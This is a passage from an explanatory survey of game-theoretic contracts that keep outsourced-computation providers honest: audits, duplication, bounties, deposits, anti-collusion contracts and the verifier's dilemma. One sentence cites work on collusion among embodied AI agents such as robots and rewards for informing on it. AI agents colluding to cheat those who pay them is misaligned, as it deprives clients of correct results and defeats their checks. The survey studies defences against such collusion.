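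The gap in the coloring example is only 0.0025, but better questioning can raise it. In classical multi-prover proofs, which were designed for malicious providers, the client always accepts a true claim and rejects a false one at least two-thirds of the time. Suppose the client pays 1/2 for a "no", 1 for a "yes" that it accepts and nothing for a "yes" that it rejects. A false "yes" then earns at most 1/3 on average, while a false "no" earns 1/2 instead of the 1 that the truth would earn. Any lie therefore costs the team at least 1/6, whatever the size of the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that two providers and three rounds of messages can do everything that larger teams can do in more rounds.

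*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) considers providers that each maximize their own payment. It also uses three-coloring as an example. The first provider earns $1 for saying that no valid coloring exists. If it says one exists, it must supply the coloring, and the client asks the second provider whether the coloring is valid. The payments are then as follows:

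| Second provider's reply | First provider earns | Second provider earns |
|---|---|---|
| The coloring is valid | $2 | $1 |
| It names a link whose ends really do match | $0 | $2 |
| It names a link whose ends do not match | $2 | $0 |

The client looks up only the two colors on the named link. The second provider earns most by approving a valid coloring and exposing an invalid one. The first provider can predict this, so it supplies a valid coloring if one exists and otherwise takes the dollar.

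This protocol is simpler than the cooperative one, but it fails if the providers share their earnings. Together they earn $3 if the second provider approves an invalid coloring, but $2 if it exposes the error. The general model also forbids communication during the protocol, so it allows less coordination than the cooperative model.

The client can ask questions that depend on earlier answers. A team of providers might give a wrong answer early on to steer the client towards more profitable questions. A provider that earns nothing from those later questions has no reason to do this, but a single provider that answers every question does. Azar and Micali remove this incentive by shrinking the payments from one round to the next, so that later gains can never make up for an early loss. With formulas of 20 variables, each payment would have to be about a trillion times smaller than the one before.

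### Why audits remain in use

In theory, rational proofs cover a very wide range of problems. Azar and Micali show that one round is enough for counting problems, and a fixed number of rounds is enough for counting problems nested inside one another. If the number of rounds can grow with the input, rational proofs cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary interactive proofs, which assume a malicious provider, cover the same problems but generally need more rounds.

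Many of these problems are too hard for any real provider. The programs that clients outsource finish in a reasonable time, so a protocol is useful only if the client's part is much quicker than running the program. *Super-efficient rational proofs* (Azar, 2014) studies clients whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Chen and colleagues explain that, with one provider and a fixed number of rounds, such a client can handle calculations that consist of a fixed number of layers of simple threshold tests. These include dividing large integers and multiplying long lists of numbers, but few whole programs have this form.

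Guo and colleagues later extended rational arguments to all programs that run in polynomial time. Their method relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a slow technique for computing on encrypted data. In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro consider it impractical and offer what they describe as the first practical version, which combines cryptographic proofs with rational ones. The client reads only a small part of the input, and its work grows with the logarithm of the input size. However, the provider has to do some of the cryptographic work that rational proofs originally avoided.

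Most of these protocols also require the provider to stay online and answer the client's random questions. Azar and Micali assume that the client asks them fairly and pays what it owes. A program on a blockchain could enforce both without requiring the provider to lock up a deposit. But such programs work best when the provider can submit everything in one message.

The standard way to remove interaction is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the provider derives each question from a hash of the conversation so far. *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, by Campanelli and Datta, shows that this breaks two of the main rational proofs. A provider can reuse an honest proof for one input on another that differs only in places the client won't read. Adding a hash of the whole input prevents this attack, but the provider can still search for a false claim for which the hash produces easy questions.

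Audits need neither a Brier payment nor a step-by-step search. They work for any program that the client can rerun and whose results it can compare, while a Brier payment requires the answer to be something like a proportion that the client can sample with little computation. The step-by-step search is more general, but the provider has to send the program's entire memory in each round. For a program that uses one gigabyte and runs for about a million steps, the provider would send at least 20 gigabytes.

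If the search's assumptions hold, a single search has about a 50% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the work, compared with 1% for auditing one job in a hundred. But if a provider falsifies only one step in a million, the client would have to repeat the search about 10,500 times per job to have a 1% chance of catching it. Auditing one job in a hundred gives the same chance, and the client reruns an average of only about 10,500 steps per job.

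## What does the client gain by giving the same job to two providers?

A client that pays two providers for each job can check every job instead of one in a hundred. It compares the two answers and recomputes the job only if they differ, which never happens when both providers work honestly.

But two lazy providers may give the same wrong answer. Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido give the example of a camera owner who pays for nearby computers to detect objects in the camera's images. A lazy provider can answer "no object found" without processing the image. Suppose the owner pays R = 10 cents an image and honest detection costs C = 6 cents. The lazy answer costs nothing, so Δ = 6 cents. If nine in ten images are empty, q = 0.9.

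The payoffs follow the pattern of the earlier two-provider game, which Belenkiy and colleagues set out in a table:

| | The other provider works honestly | The other provider gives the lazy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | R − C | R − C |
| Lazy answer | qR − (1 − q)F − (C − Δ) | R − (C − Δ) |

If the other provider is lazy, a provider earns 10 cents by being lazy and 4 by working honestly, so both being lazy is an equilibrium however large the fine. If the other provider works honestly, a lazy provider earns 9 − 0.1F cents, so both working honestly is an equilibrium only if the fine F is at least 50 cents. With a smaller fine, the only equilibrium is for both to be lazy.

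Two providers can both skip the work and return matching answers without communicating, because each can guess the other's lazy answer. In Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido's protocol, the client and the first provider each contribute a random number, and the sum selects the second provider from a list. Neither provider learns who the other is, so they can't make a plan in advance, but both can still answer "no object found" without doing the work.

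Hashing the computation's inner state stops two providers from passing the check by both giving the obvious lazy answer, since their hashes must match too. But they could still both run the same program that needs less computation and hash its steps. Providers who are paired repeatedly have a reason to keep doing this. Belenkiy and colleagues expect each provider to cheat until the other works honestly, so they have the client draw a new group at random for every job.

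*Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (Nix and Kantarcioglu, 2012) studies database queries and assumes that two cheating providers never give the same wrong answer. Even then, cheating by both providers can be an equilibrium under the paper's first contract, which fines both if their answers differ. A provider that expects the other to cheat will be fined whenever the client compares answers, so it may as well save the cost of computing. The second contract removes this problem because the client audits the disputed query and fines only the provider that was wrong.

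Like Pham and colleagues, Nix and Kantarcioglu have the client duplicate only some of its jobs. Nix and Kantarcioglu's algebra contains a sign error. With that corrected, a client that doesn't know the providers' costs needs to duplicate a share R/(R + 2F) of its jobs. This is the earlier formula with the price, R, in place of the cost.

### Relying on a few honest providers

Suppose a share h of all providers is honest even when cheating pays better, and the client gives each job to m providers chosen at random. In the worst case, everyone else submits the same wrong answer. A cheating provider then escapes only if none of the other m − 1 is honest, so the client catches it with probability

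1 − (1 − h)^(m−1).

Belenkiy and colleagues put this probability into their cost-free condition, F/R ≥ (1 − p)/p. If 5% of providers are honest and the providers hash their steps, so that q is practically zero, the results are as follows:

| Providers per job | Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest fine, as a multiple of the price | Total payment, as a multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 19 | 2 |
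| 5 | 19% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 37% | 1.7 | 10 |
| 15 | 51% | 0.95 | 15 |

Hiring more providers is an expensive way to reduce the fine, and Belenkiy and colleagues find that two are enough in most cases. Even the second provider looks like poor value compared with auditing. Auditing one job in twenty also gives a 5% chance of catching a cheat, and it costs less than a second provider unless an audit costs more than twenty times the price of the job.

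However, the 5% applies only if all the rational providers cheat. Once the fine deters them from cheating, almost any partner will expose a wrong answer, so the client catches nearly every mistake by a faulty or malicious provider. Random audits would still catch only one in twenty.

The client has to base the fine on what the providers believe about one another. In the opening example, the client pays $10 for a batch, and the large model costs $6 to run while the small one costs $1. If the client thinks 5% of providers are honest, it sets the fine at $190. But if the providers think only 2% are honest, a provider expects to earn $5 by cheating (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 − 1), compared with $4 for honest work.

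A client that is unsure of h can also audit some of the matching answers. If it audits 5% of them, a cheat escapes with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the smallest sufficient fine drops from 19 times the price to 9.3 times. The audits give some protection even if no provider is honest.

### Paying a provider to expose the other

The bounty from the earlier game works without any honest providers. If the other provider is lazy, its answer is wrong with probability 1 − q, so with a bounty of b, honest work earns an average of

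R − C + (1 − q)b.

A provider that is also lazy earns R − (C − Δ), so honest work pays at least as well when b ≥ Δ/(1 − q). The saving Δ can't exceed the cost C, and no provider would take the job if C exceeded R, so a client that knows neither Δ nor C can offer a bounty of R/(1 − q). The camera owner needs a bounty of 60 cents, or a dollar if it doesn't know the costs.

Belenkiy and colleagues conclude that any positive fine is enough alongside this bounty. That is true when q is close to zero, as it is with hashed steps. Without hashing, the camera owner still needs the 50-cent fine, because the bounty doesn't change what a lazy provider earns when its partner is honest.

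In Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido's version, the cheating provider pays the bounty on top of the fine, so the bounty itself deters cheating. This rule also prevents a simple fraud. Suppose instead that the camera owner pays a one-dollar bounty and sets the fine at 51 cents. Two providers could agree that one will answer wrongly on purpose. The one that answered correctly would earn 104 cents and the other would lose 51, leaving the pair with 53 cents, compared with 8 for honest work. If the provider that answered wrongly had to pay the bounty too, the pair would lose 47 cents.

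### When one provider copies the other

A client can use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, to collect the answers, compare them and pay the providers. But anyone can read what the providers send to the contract, so the second provider can wait for the first one's answer and copy it. *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) shows that this copy attack defeats every earlier replication scheme with proven incentives when a smart contract runs the scheme.

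With the ten-dollar batch, a copier earns ten dollars and an honest provider earns four. The copier never pays a fine, because its answer always matches. A ten-dollar bounty for exposing a wrong answer would make working more profitable than copying only if the copier expected the first provider to cheat more than 60% of the time. *Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts* (Nabi, 2020) describes the possible outcomes of copying. If the first answer is right, the client has paid twice for one computation. If a malicious provider sent the first answer, the contract accepts a wrong result and pays both providers.

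Nabi's remedy is to ask each provider a question that only someone who ran the program can answer. Along with its result, each provider submits the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider hashes every intermediate state of the program, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If the results match, the contract asks each provider about a different state. The provider must supply that state's hash and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. A provider that copied the root can't work backwards from it to the hashes below. The contract must avoid asking about two states from the same pair, since the first provider's reply would then contain everything the copier needs.

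Küpçü and Safavi-Naini combine two lightweight checks of the providers' responses with a reward, a fine and a bounty. They prove that, when these three amounts are set suitably, the only Nash equilibrium is for both providers to compute honestly.

The other approach is to hide the answers until both providers have submitted theirs. Each provider first submits a commitment, such as a hash of its answer together with a secret random number, and later reveals the answer and the number. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for language models. It also allows for small rounding differences when comparing the models' internal values, which isn't possible when comparing Merkle roots.

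A provider may be able to copy another's answer even when it is hidden. *Secure Replication-Based Outsourced Computation Using Smart Contracts* (2023) examines a type of encryption that lets the contract test whether two encrypted answers are equal. A lazy provider can take another's encrypted answer and forge a new one that passes the test, without learning the answer. The paper proposes a version that prevents this. Biçer and Küpçü's *Delegate* (2026) presents a commitment protocol for any number of providers that blocks copying, whereas earlier schemes only made it unprofitable.

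Copying has also been a problem in practice. On Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI services, validators score the providers and earn more when their scores agree with the consensus. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to read the others' published scores and submit their stake-weighted median. They earned a higher return than any single honest validator, since honest validators sometimes disagree. The network can now keep scores encrypted for a set period, so copiers see only old ones. But Bittensor warns that nothing can prevent copying if the providers' performance hardly changes, because the old scores are then still accurate. A client whose jobs are new each time doesn't have this problem.

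### The Minimal Refereed Mechanism

Bounties require the client to be able to recompute the whole job when the answers differ. A later contract by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, has the same requirement. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, remove it with their Minimal Refereed Mechanism, which combines a bounty with refereed delegation.

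1. Each provider runs the program and privately sends the client its answer, the number of steps, and the root of a Merkle tree covering the contents of the program's memory after every step.
2. If the two reports are identical, the client pays each provider the cost of the work plus a small profit.
3. If they differ, the client acts as referee. It follows the two trees down to a point where they diverge, and checks a single step of the program or a short chain of hashes. Each provider it declares a winner receives more than twice the cost of honest work. A loser receives nothing, but pays no fine.

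The client's work grows only with the logarithm of the program's running time and memory. For a program with a trillion steps and a billion memory cells, the tree has about 70 levels. The providers do much more work because they must update the tree after every step, which takes around 30 hashes in this example. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend the mechanism mainly for programs that use little memory.

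An honest provider always wins a dispute. If both providers lie, the referee may declare either one or neither the winner, because it checks only a small part of the computation. It practically never declares both winners, since that would require two different inputs with the same hash.

These limited guarantees are enough to make honest computation the only equilibrium. In the ten-dollar batch example, ignoring the small costs of hashing and answering the referee, honest work costs a provider six dollars. Each provider receives ten dollars if the reports match, and a provider that wins a dispute receives twenty. If both run the small model and submit the same report, each makes a profit of nine dollars. Either could make fourteen by running the large model and winning the dispute, so this is not an equilibrium.

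Suppose instead that both providers lie and their reports differ. A provider that switched to honest work would be certain to win and would earn fourteen dollars. A liar can earn at most twenty, and only if the referee picks its report, so lying pays at least as well as honest work only if it wins at least 70% of the time. The two providers can't both win that often, so at least one would do better by working honestly, whatever rule the referee uses to choose between two liars. The winner's payment must be more than twice the cost of honest work so that each liar would have to win more than half the time for lying to pay as well. Kong and colleagues extend the proof to providers that choose their strategies at random.

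However, honest work isn't a dominant strategy with two providers, whereas it is when the client recomputes the job and the bounty is large enough. If one provider stops after 1,000 steps and reports whatever it has, the other can win by running 1,001 steps and claiming that the program ended there. The first would then want to run 1,002, so this kind of cheating can't be an equilibrium. But a provider that correctly predicts when its partner will stop can earn more by cheating than by finishing the job.

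Talking beforehand doesn't help the providers, because each still gains by breaking its promise. An enforceable agreement to share the money would help them, because their joint profit falls from $18 to $13 if one breaks its promise.

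## Can contracts stop two providers from colluding?

Two providers can agree to send the same wrong answer, but each must trust the other not to break the agreement and collect a bounty. A smart contract can replace that trust by holding a deposit from each provider, which the provider forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Dong and colleagues show how simple such a contract is and design a way for the client to respond.

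"Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality" (Dong et al., 2017) describes three contracts. With the Prisoner's contract, the client hires two providers and makes it profitable for each to betray the other. With the Colluder's contract, the providers bind themselves to cheat together anyway. With the Traitor's contract, the client pays one of them to inform on the other.

Suppose the client pays each provider R = 1.2 for a job that costs C = 1 to do honestly, while a made-up answer costs nothing. The client can't run the job itself, but a trusted third party will recompute it for a fee of K = 3. The fee has to be more than 2R, or the client would have no reason to hire the providers. Each provider pays the client a deposit of D = 5 before starting.

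### The Prisoner's contract

If the two answers match, the client pays both providers and returns their deposits. If the answers differ, or one is missing, the third party recomputes the job, and any provider that was wrong loses its deposit. If the other provider was right, it receives its payment, its deposit and a bonus of D − K = 2, the remainder of the cheater's deposit after the third party's fee. Each cell shows A's payoff, then B's.

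| | B sends the right answer | B sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the right answer | 0.2, 0.2 | 2.2, −5 |
| A sends the agreed wrong answer | −5, 2.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Cheating together earns each provider 1.2, but betraying a cheating partner earns 2.2. Giving the right answer therefore pays best whatever the other provider does, as long as D exceeds C + K, which is 4 here. Dong and colleagues prove that the unique sequential equilibrium is then for both providers to work honestly. A sequential equilibrium is a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action must be its best at every point where it might have to move, given what it believes has happened so far.

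Belenkiy and colleagues' bounty creates a similar game, but their client has to recompute the job itself, whereas here the cheater's deposit covers the cost of the dispute. If one provider cheats, the client pays 1.2 for the right answer, half its usual bill. The providers can't profit from staging a disagreement, because together they would lose 2.8.

The simple form of the copy attack described by Küpçü and Safavi-Naini doesn't work here, because each provider puts only a commitment to its answer on the blockchain and opens that commitment to the client through a private channel.

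The deposit is large compared with the price. Since K is more than 2R, D must be more than C + 2R, which is 3.4 in the example even with the lowest possible fee. Dong and colleagues also don't distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones, so an honest provider whose machine makes a mistake loses its deposit and the cost of the work. The total loss is 6, equal to its profit on thirty jobs.

### The Colluder's contract

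The Prisoner's contract works only if the providers can't make enforceable promises to each other. Suppose provider A offers provider B a bribe of 0.5 to join it in cheating. A pays the bribe and a collusion deposit of 8 into a smart contract, and B adds a collusion deposit of 8. Both promise to send the client the same answer, which A picks at random.

The Colluder's contract then checks what the two providers submitted to the client's contract. The commitments hide the answers, but A prepared both commitments in advance, so the contract only needs to check whether the providers used them. If both did, they get their collusion deposits back and B receives the bribe. If only one did, that provider gets all the money. If neither did, each gets its own money back.

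| | B sends the right answer | B sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the right answer | 0.2, 0.2 | −6.3, 3.5 |
| A sends the agreed wrong answer | 3, −5.8 | 0.7, 1.7 |

Whatever A does, B now earns more by sending the agreed wrong answer. A can predict this, so it sends the wrong answer too and earns 0.7 instead of losing 6.3. Both earn more than the 0.2 from honest work, and cheating together is now the unique sequential equilibrium. The bribe must be smaller than C, or A would do better by working honestly. B would gain from colluding even without a bribe.

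Dong and colleagues require the collusion deposit to exceed R − C + 2D − K minus the bribe, which is 6.7 in the example. Above that amount, B would keep its promise even if it expected A to send some other wrong answer. If each provider expects the other to keep its word, any collusion deposit above 1 is enough to make betrayal unprofitable. Without a collusion deposit, A would gain 1 by betraying B, and B would gain 0.5 by betraying A, since it would give up the bribe.

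The client could raise D to make betrayal more rewarding, but the providers could respond by raising the collusion deposit. If D were 10, A would gain 6 by betraying B, and a collusion deposit of slightly more than 6 would cancel that gain. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017) describes these contracts and counter-contracts as an endless loop. The fees would be too low to discourage the providers. When Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum in 2017, the Colluder's contract cost about $0.42 and the Prisoner's contract $0.65 without a dispute.

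### The Traitor's contract

To get out of the loop, Dong and colleagues have the client pay B to report the collusion while still appearing to go along with it.

1. A proposes the plot and pays its money into the Colluder's contract. B doesn't join yet.
2. B reports the plot, and B and the client sign the Traitor's contract. The client deposits R + 2D − K = 8.2, and B deposits K = 3.
3. B joins the Colluder's contract and then does the job properly. It sends the agreed wrong answer through the Prisoner's contract, as it promised A, and the right answer through the Traitor's contract.
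4. The client calls in the third party even though the answers in the Prisoner's contract match. The third party finds both answers wrong, and both providers lose their deposits of 5.
5. The Traitor's contract pays B the client's 8.2 and returns B's 3. The Colluder's contract sees that both providers sent the agreed answer, so it returns the collusion deposits and pays B the bribe.

The 8.2 repays B's lost deposit of 5 and adds what an open betrayer would have received, the normal payment of 1.2 and the bonus of 2. B also keeps the bribe of 0.5. After subtracting the deposit and the work's cost of 1, B earns 8.2 + 0.5 − 5 − 1 = 2.7. The table compares B's options once A has paid into the Colluder's contract. If B joins, A sends the agreed wrong answer.

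| B's choice | B earns | A earns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to join | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Join and stay silent | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Join, but send the client the right answer openly | −5.8 | 3 |
| Join, report the plot and secretly supply the right answer | 2.7 | −5.5 |
| Join and report the plot without supplying the right answer | −4.5 | −5.5 |

B's best choice is to join the plot and report it, which would cost A 5.5. A can predict this, so it never proposes the plot, and both providers work honestly. The client never has to pay the reward. If it did, the two forfeited deposits would cover all but 1.2 of the combined cost of the reward and the third party's fee.

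B's deposit of 3 discourages false reports. If the third party finds both answers right, the client keeps the 3 to cover the fee, and B loses 2.8 overall. This is also why B has to wait to report until A has committed its money. If B reported earlier, A could drop the plot and send the right answer, which would make B's report false.

The client signs the Traitor's contract only with the first provider to report the collusion. Dong and colleagues think that when only two providers collude, forgiving both would be too generous. They draw on the economics of cartels, where fines are a major deterrent to collusion and the members' main problem is that each can often profit by secretly breaking the agreement.

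### Plots that the Traitor's contract misses

Dong and colleagues argue that the providers would gain nothing from another counter-contract, because once the third party steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the providers could add a clause to the Colluder's contract that destroys both collusion deposits if the client disputes two matching answers. The blockchain would record the dispute publicly, and the client has no reason to dispute matching answers unless somebody has informed. B would then get at most 2.7 − 8 = −5.3 for informing and 1.7 for staying silent, so collusion would be profitable again.

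The clause has to destroy the money, because if A received it instead, A could report the plot and collect B's deposit. Dong and colleagues rule out destroying money by assuming that it moves only among the parties in the model, but a smart contract can send it to an address that nobody controls. The client could respond by offering informers a larger reward, which would start the loop again.

The providers could also share a correct answer. Khouzani and colleagues leave for future work the possibility that providers able to make binding agreements might pass the honest result to each other. In the example, A could do the job and sell the answer to B for 0.5. Each would then earn 0.7 instead of 0.2. A smart contract could hold a deposit from A to protect B against buying a wrong answer. The Traitor's contract can't break up this arrangement, because the third party would find both answers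 correct and B would lose its 3 for a false report. The client still gets a correct answer if A computes correctly, but it pays for two computations and receives one. If A makes a mistake, both answers will be wrong and the client won't notice.

Some providers trust each other without a contract. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) criticizes Dong and colleagues for leaving out this case. Two providers that share their profits earn 2.4 by cheating and 0.4 by working honestly. If one informs on the other, they lose 2.8 between them, so neither will inform. The same is true of two providers with the same owner, which is why Dong and colleagues assume that each provider acts in its own interest. They also exclude outside payments, such as a bribe from the client's competitor, and suggest raising the deposit above any such payment.

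Trust can also develop between separate companies that often receive the same jobs. Suppose A and B would never cooperate again after a betrayal. With the Colluder's contract in place, B earns 1.7 per job by staying silent. If it informs, it earns 2.7 once and 0.2 on each later job. Silence pays at least as well if, after every job, the chance of another job together is at least 40%. Even without a Colluder's contract, cheating together can be stable when this chance is at least 50%. The client can keep the chance low by drawing each pair at random from a large pool of providers.

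In *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (2026), Wang, Ren and Song argue that repeated jobs make deposit-based schemes ineffective, because the profits from collusion add up and the providers come to trust each other. Their scheme gives each provider a reputation certificate, which the outsourcing contract updates automatically. A provider that cheats risks losing future work as well as its deposit. In their example, successful collusion raises each provider's profit by an average of 1, so collusion would be unprofitable for a provider certain to be caught only if it lost more than five future jobs.

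A provider's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the cheating. Dong and colleagues make this point about a simpler proposal, in which providers sign their answers and the client publicizes any wrong ones. If the providers collude, a client that can't recompute the job won't know that the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also add a public contract for reporting a proposed plot before the second provider has signed the Colluder's contract. At that point the informer hasn't promised anything, so the Colluder's contract can't punish it, and it doesn't need to keep the report secret. This avoids the clause that destroys the collusion deposits, but a provider that expects to profit from many future plots may still stay silent.

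### Other uses and larger groups

Other researchers have applied the same ideas elsewhere. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) reuses the three contracts for two servers that help organizations find the records their databases have in common without revealing the rest. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) addresses collusion among embodied AI agents, such as robots. It sets the reward for reporting above the largest possible gain from collusion and gives no reward to an agent that waits until after the collusion. This makes early reporting the best choice as long as the other agents can't punish the informer. Even a reward larger than the gain from collusion may be smaller than the deposit an informer would lose.

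With more than two providers, the client has to consider collusion in groups of any size. According to Biçer and Küpçü, earlier schemes either handle only two providers or lack a proof of security against groups whose members cooperate fully. Their *Delegate* protocol has such a proof.

Collusion in larger groups also depends heavily on whether members can make binding commitments to one another. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) studies a network whose members are paid to store data and audit one another. If colluding members can't make binding commitments, then under certain conditions honest behavior is the only equilibrium in which no group of fewer than half the providers can gain by deviating together. A group that can commit, for instance through a smart contract, behaves like a single provider. If such a group makes up no more than half the network, the paper shows only that its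 total gains are limited.

### One audited provider or two

The Prisoner's and Traitor's contracts both need a third party that can recompute the job. A client with access to one could instead hire a single provider and have the third party audit some of the provider's answers.

With the same price and deposit, honest work is the provider's best choice if a(1.2 + 5) ≥ 1, so the client must audit about 16% of jobs. The client's average cost per job is 1.2 + 0.16 × 3, or about 1.68, compared with 2.4 for two providers. The single provider also has nobody to collude with. Auditing is cheaper for any numbers that satisfy Dong and colleagues' conditions. Because D exceeds C + K, the audits cost less than C per job on average, while a second provider costs at least C.

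The Prisoner's contract does have two advantages over random audits. The third party never has to do any work if the providers are rational, whereas audits would require regular work from it. Duplication also catches far more accidental mistakes.

Khouzani and colleagues look for the client's cheapest contract when the providers know which jobs they share and can agree on a wrong answer. Let F be the largest fine the client can collect and g the cost of an audit. If F is at least g − C, the cheapest contract uses one provider and random audits, provided the client can carry out enough of them. The deposit D in the Prisoner's contract is greater than C + K, so it always meets this condition on F.

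When F is less than g − C, hiring two providers for every job can be cheaper, even if they can collude. This reverses the pattern for providers that can't communicate, where large fines favor duplication. But duplication is worthwhile here only with a bounty, which gives each provider a reason to stop colluding.

Suppose C = 1, an audit costs 9, and the client can collect a fine of only 1. The client gives every job to two providers and pays each of them 1. It audits as many of their disagreements as it can and pays a bounty to the provider that was right. The bounty, B, is the largest amount the client can credibly promise on one job, which is 10 here. The client also has to decide how to handle disagreements it doesn't audit.

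| When the client does not audit a disagreement | Share of jobs it must be able to audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It pays neither provider, and charges no fines at all | 2C/B | 20% |
| It pays both in full | The larger of C/(C + F) and C/(B − C) | 50% |
| It pays both the amount that works best | The larger of 2C/(B + F) and (4C − B)/B | 18% |

Fining both providers for an unaudited disagreement would also punish an honest provider for exposing its partner, so the best fine under the first rule is zero. Paying both in full removes that risk, but it requires much more audit capacity because a provider that cheats alone gets paid unless the client audits the disagreement. The best compromise in the example is to pay both providers about 0.22.

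The contract works because the client could carry out the audits if it had to. When both providers work honestly, their answers always match, so the client neither audits nor pays a bounty. Each job costs the client 2, compared with 5 under the best contract with one provider and the same fine. A client with a thousand jobs a day would still need the capacity for about two hundred audits to make its promise believable.

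Khouzani and colleagues assume that the providers can't make binding commitments. Suppose the client uses the first rule and can audit a quarter of its jobs. A provider that betrays its partner expects 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5, compared with 1 for cheating together. Dong and colleagues point out that an agreement like the Colluder's contract would make collusion an equilibrium again. In this example, a collusion deposit of more than 0.5 would be enough to do that.

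The providers might also stage a disagreement and share the bounty, a possibility Khouzani and colleagues leave for later work. If the client can audit 40% of its jobs, a staged disagreement earns the pair an average of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 per job, compared with 2 for sending the same wrong answer. More audit capacity makes betrayal more attractive, but it also makes this fraud more profitable because the client pays the bounty itself. Funding the bounty with a fine on the losing provider would prevent this, but a client in this position can collect only small fines.

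## Why would anyone pay the cost of checking, if cheating is rare?

The schemes described so far depend on somebody carrying out audits as promised. A client that can't rerun the job itself has to hire a verifier, and a rational verifier checks only if checking is more profitable than skipping the check.

Suppose the client pays a verifier seven dollars to rerun each ten-dollar batch on the large model and report "success" or "failure". The rerun costs the verifier six dollars. If the fine is large enough to keep providers honest, every check ends in "success". A verifier that reports "success" without running anything then sends the same reports as an honest one, but keeps seven dollars per batch instead of one. Once providers expect this, the fine no longer deters them, and they switch to the small model.

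Luu, Teutsch and colleagues described this problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. Their example was Ethereum, a blockchain then run by computers called miners. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that miners were supposed to check every transaction but earned money only for being the first to solve the next puzzle. A miner that skipped a slow check got a head start on that puzzle.

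### Why honest checking is unstable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) formalize the dilemma as a theorem. If verifiers report only "success" or "failure", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no Nash equilibrium exists in which the provider always works honestly and the verifiers always check.

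Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the provider is honest and the verifier checks. Every check would end in "success", so a verifier that skipped the check and reported "success" would receive the same pay and save the cost of checking. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, so this can't be an equilibrium.

If a verifier is certain that no one is cheating, a reward for catching cheats gives it no incentive to check, however large the reward is.

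A client that does its own audits is also tempted to skip them, since each skipped audit saves money. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by assuming that the client was committed to its audit rate. Giving the same job to two providers also avoids it, because each must report an answer and usually can't know the answer without doing the work.

### How much cheating makes checking worthwhile

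Let ε be the share of results that are false, g the cost of a check, and B the extra pay for catching a false result rather than approving it. Checking raises a verifier's average income by εB, so it pays only if

ε ≥ g/B.

If a check costs $6 and the checker earns a $60 bounty for each false result it finds, at least one result in ten must be false for the checker to break even. If only one in a thousand is false, the bounty has to be $6,000. Zhao and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for their training scheme and point out that no fixed bounty is large enough for every cheating rate.

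Verifiers may also do only some of the checks assigned to them. Zhao and colleagues simulate verifiers that should each check 50 of a training run's 1,000 stages, when dishonest providers fake one stage in ten. Even with many dishonest providers, a verifier does best by stopping after 20 to 30 stages. If the provider is dishonest, the verifier has an 88–96% chance of having found a fake by then, and further checks add little to its income.

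If neither side can commit to a strategy, they reach a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Suppose again that using the small model saves the provider five dollars, that the small model's answers are always wrong, and that a provider that gets caught loses its ten-dollar payment and pays a fifty-dollar fine. The client gives the whole sixty dollars to the verifier as a bounty.

- The provider is indifferent between cheating and working when a(R + F) = Δ, so verifiers check a = 5/60, or one batch in twelve.
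- The verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking when εB = g, so providers cheat on ε = 6/60, or one batch in ten.

Verifiers would stop checking if providers cheated less often, making cheating profitable again, and would check everything if providers cheated more often. The client ends up accepting wrong answers for about 9% of its batches. With the same payments but a firm commitment to audit one batch in ten, a rational provider would never cheat.

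Raising the fine may even lead the client to accept more wrong answers. If the fine rises to $500 and the bounty stays at $60, verifiers need to check only about 1% of batches to keep the provider indifferent between cheating and computing honestly. Providers still cheat on one batch in ten, because their cheating rate depends only on g and B, and the client now accepts nearly all of those wrong answers. If the client uses the larger fine to pay a bounty of $510, the cheating rate drops to 1.2%.

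Hiring a second verifier doesn't help either. The two together still check one batch in twelve, but each must sometimes share the bounty, so the cheating rate rises slightly, to 10.2%. *It Takes Two* finds a mixed equilibrium of this kind in opML, a protocol for running machine-learning models with results checked on a blockchain.

### Settling a dispute by rerunning one step

A verifier that finds a wrong answer has to convince a judge. If the judge must rerun the whole job, it has to be paid too, and may be just as lazy as the verifier. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's refereed delegation, which the Minimal Refereed Mechanism builds on, leaves the judge very little work.

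Suppose two parties disagree about the result of a program with a trillion steps. The referee compares hashes of their states halfway through to find which half contains the first difference, then repeats the process within that half. After about 40 rounds of this search, called bisection, only one step is left to rerun.

Jain and colleagues need only two rounds for some problems. Suppose a provider has multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a challenger disputes one entry of the result. That entry is a sum of products, say 1 × 4 + 2 × 5, and the provider's answer is 15 instead of 14.

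1. The challenger names the entry and lists the running totals, 0, 4 and 14. The judges see that the last total differs from the provider's 15.
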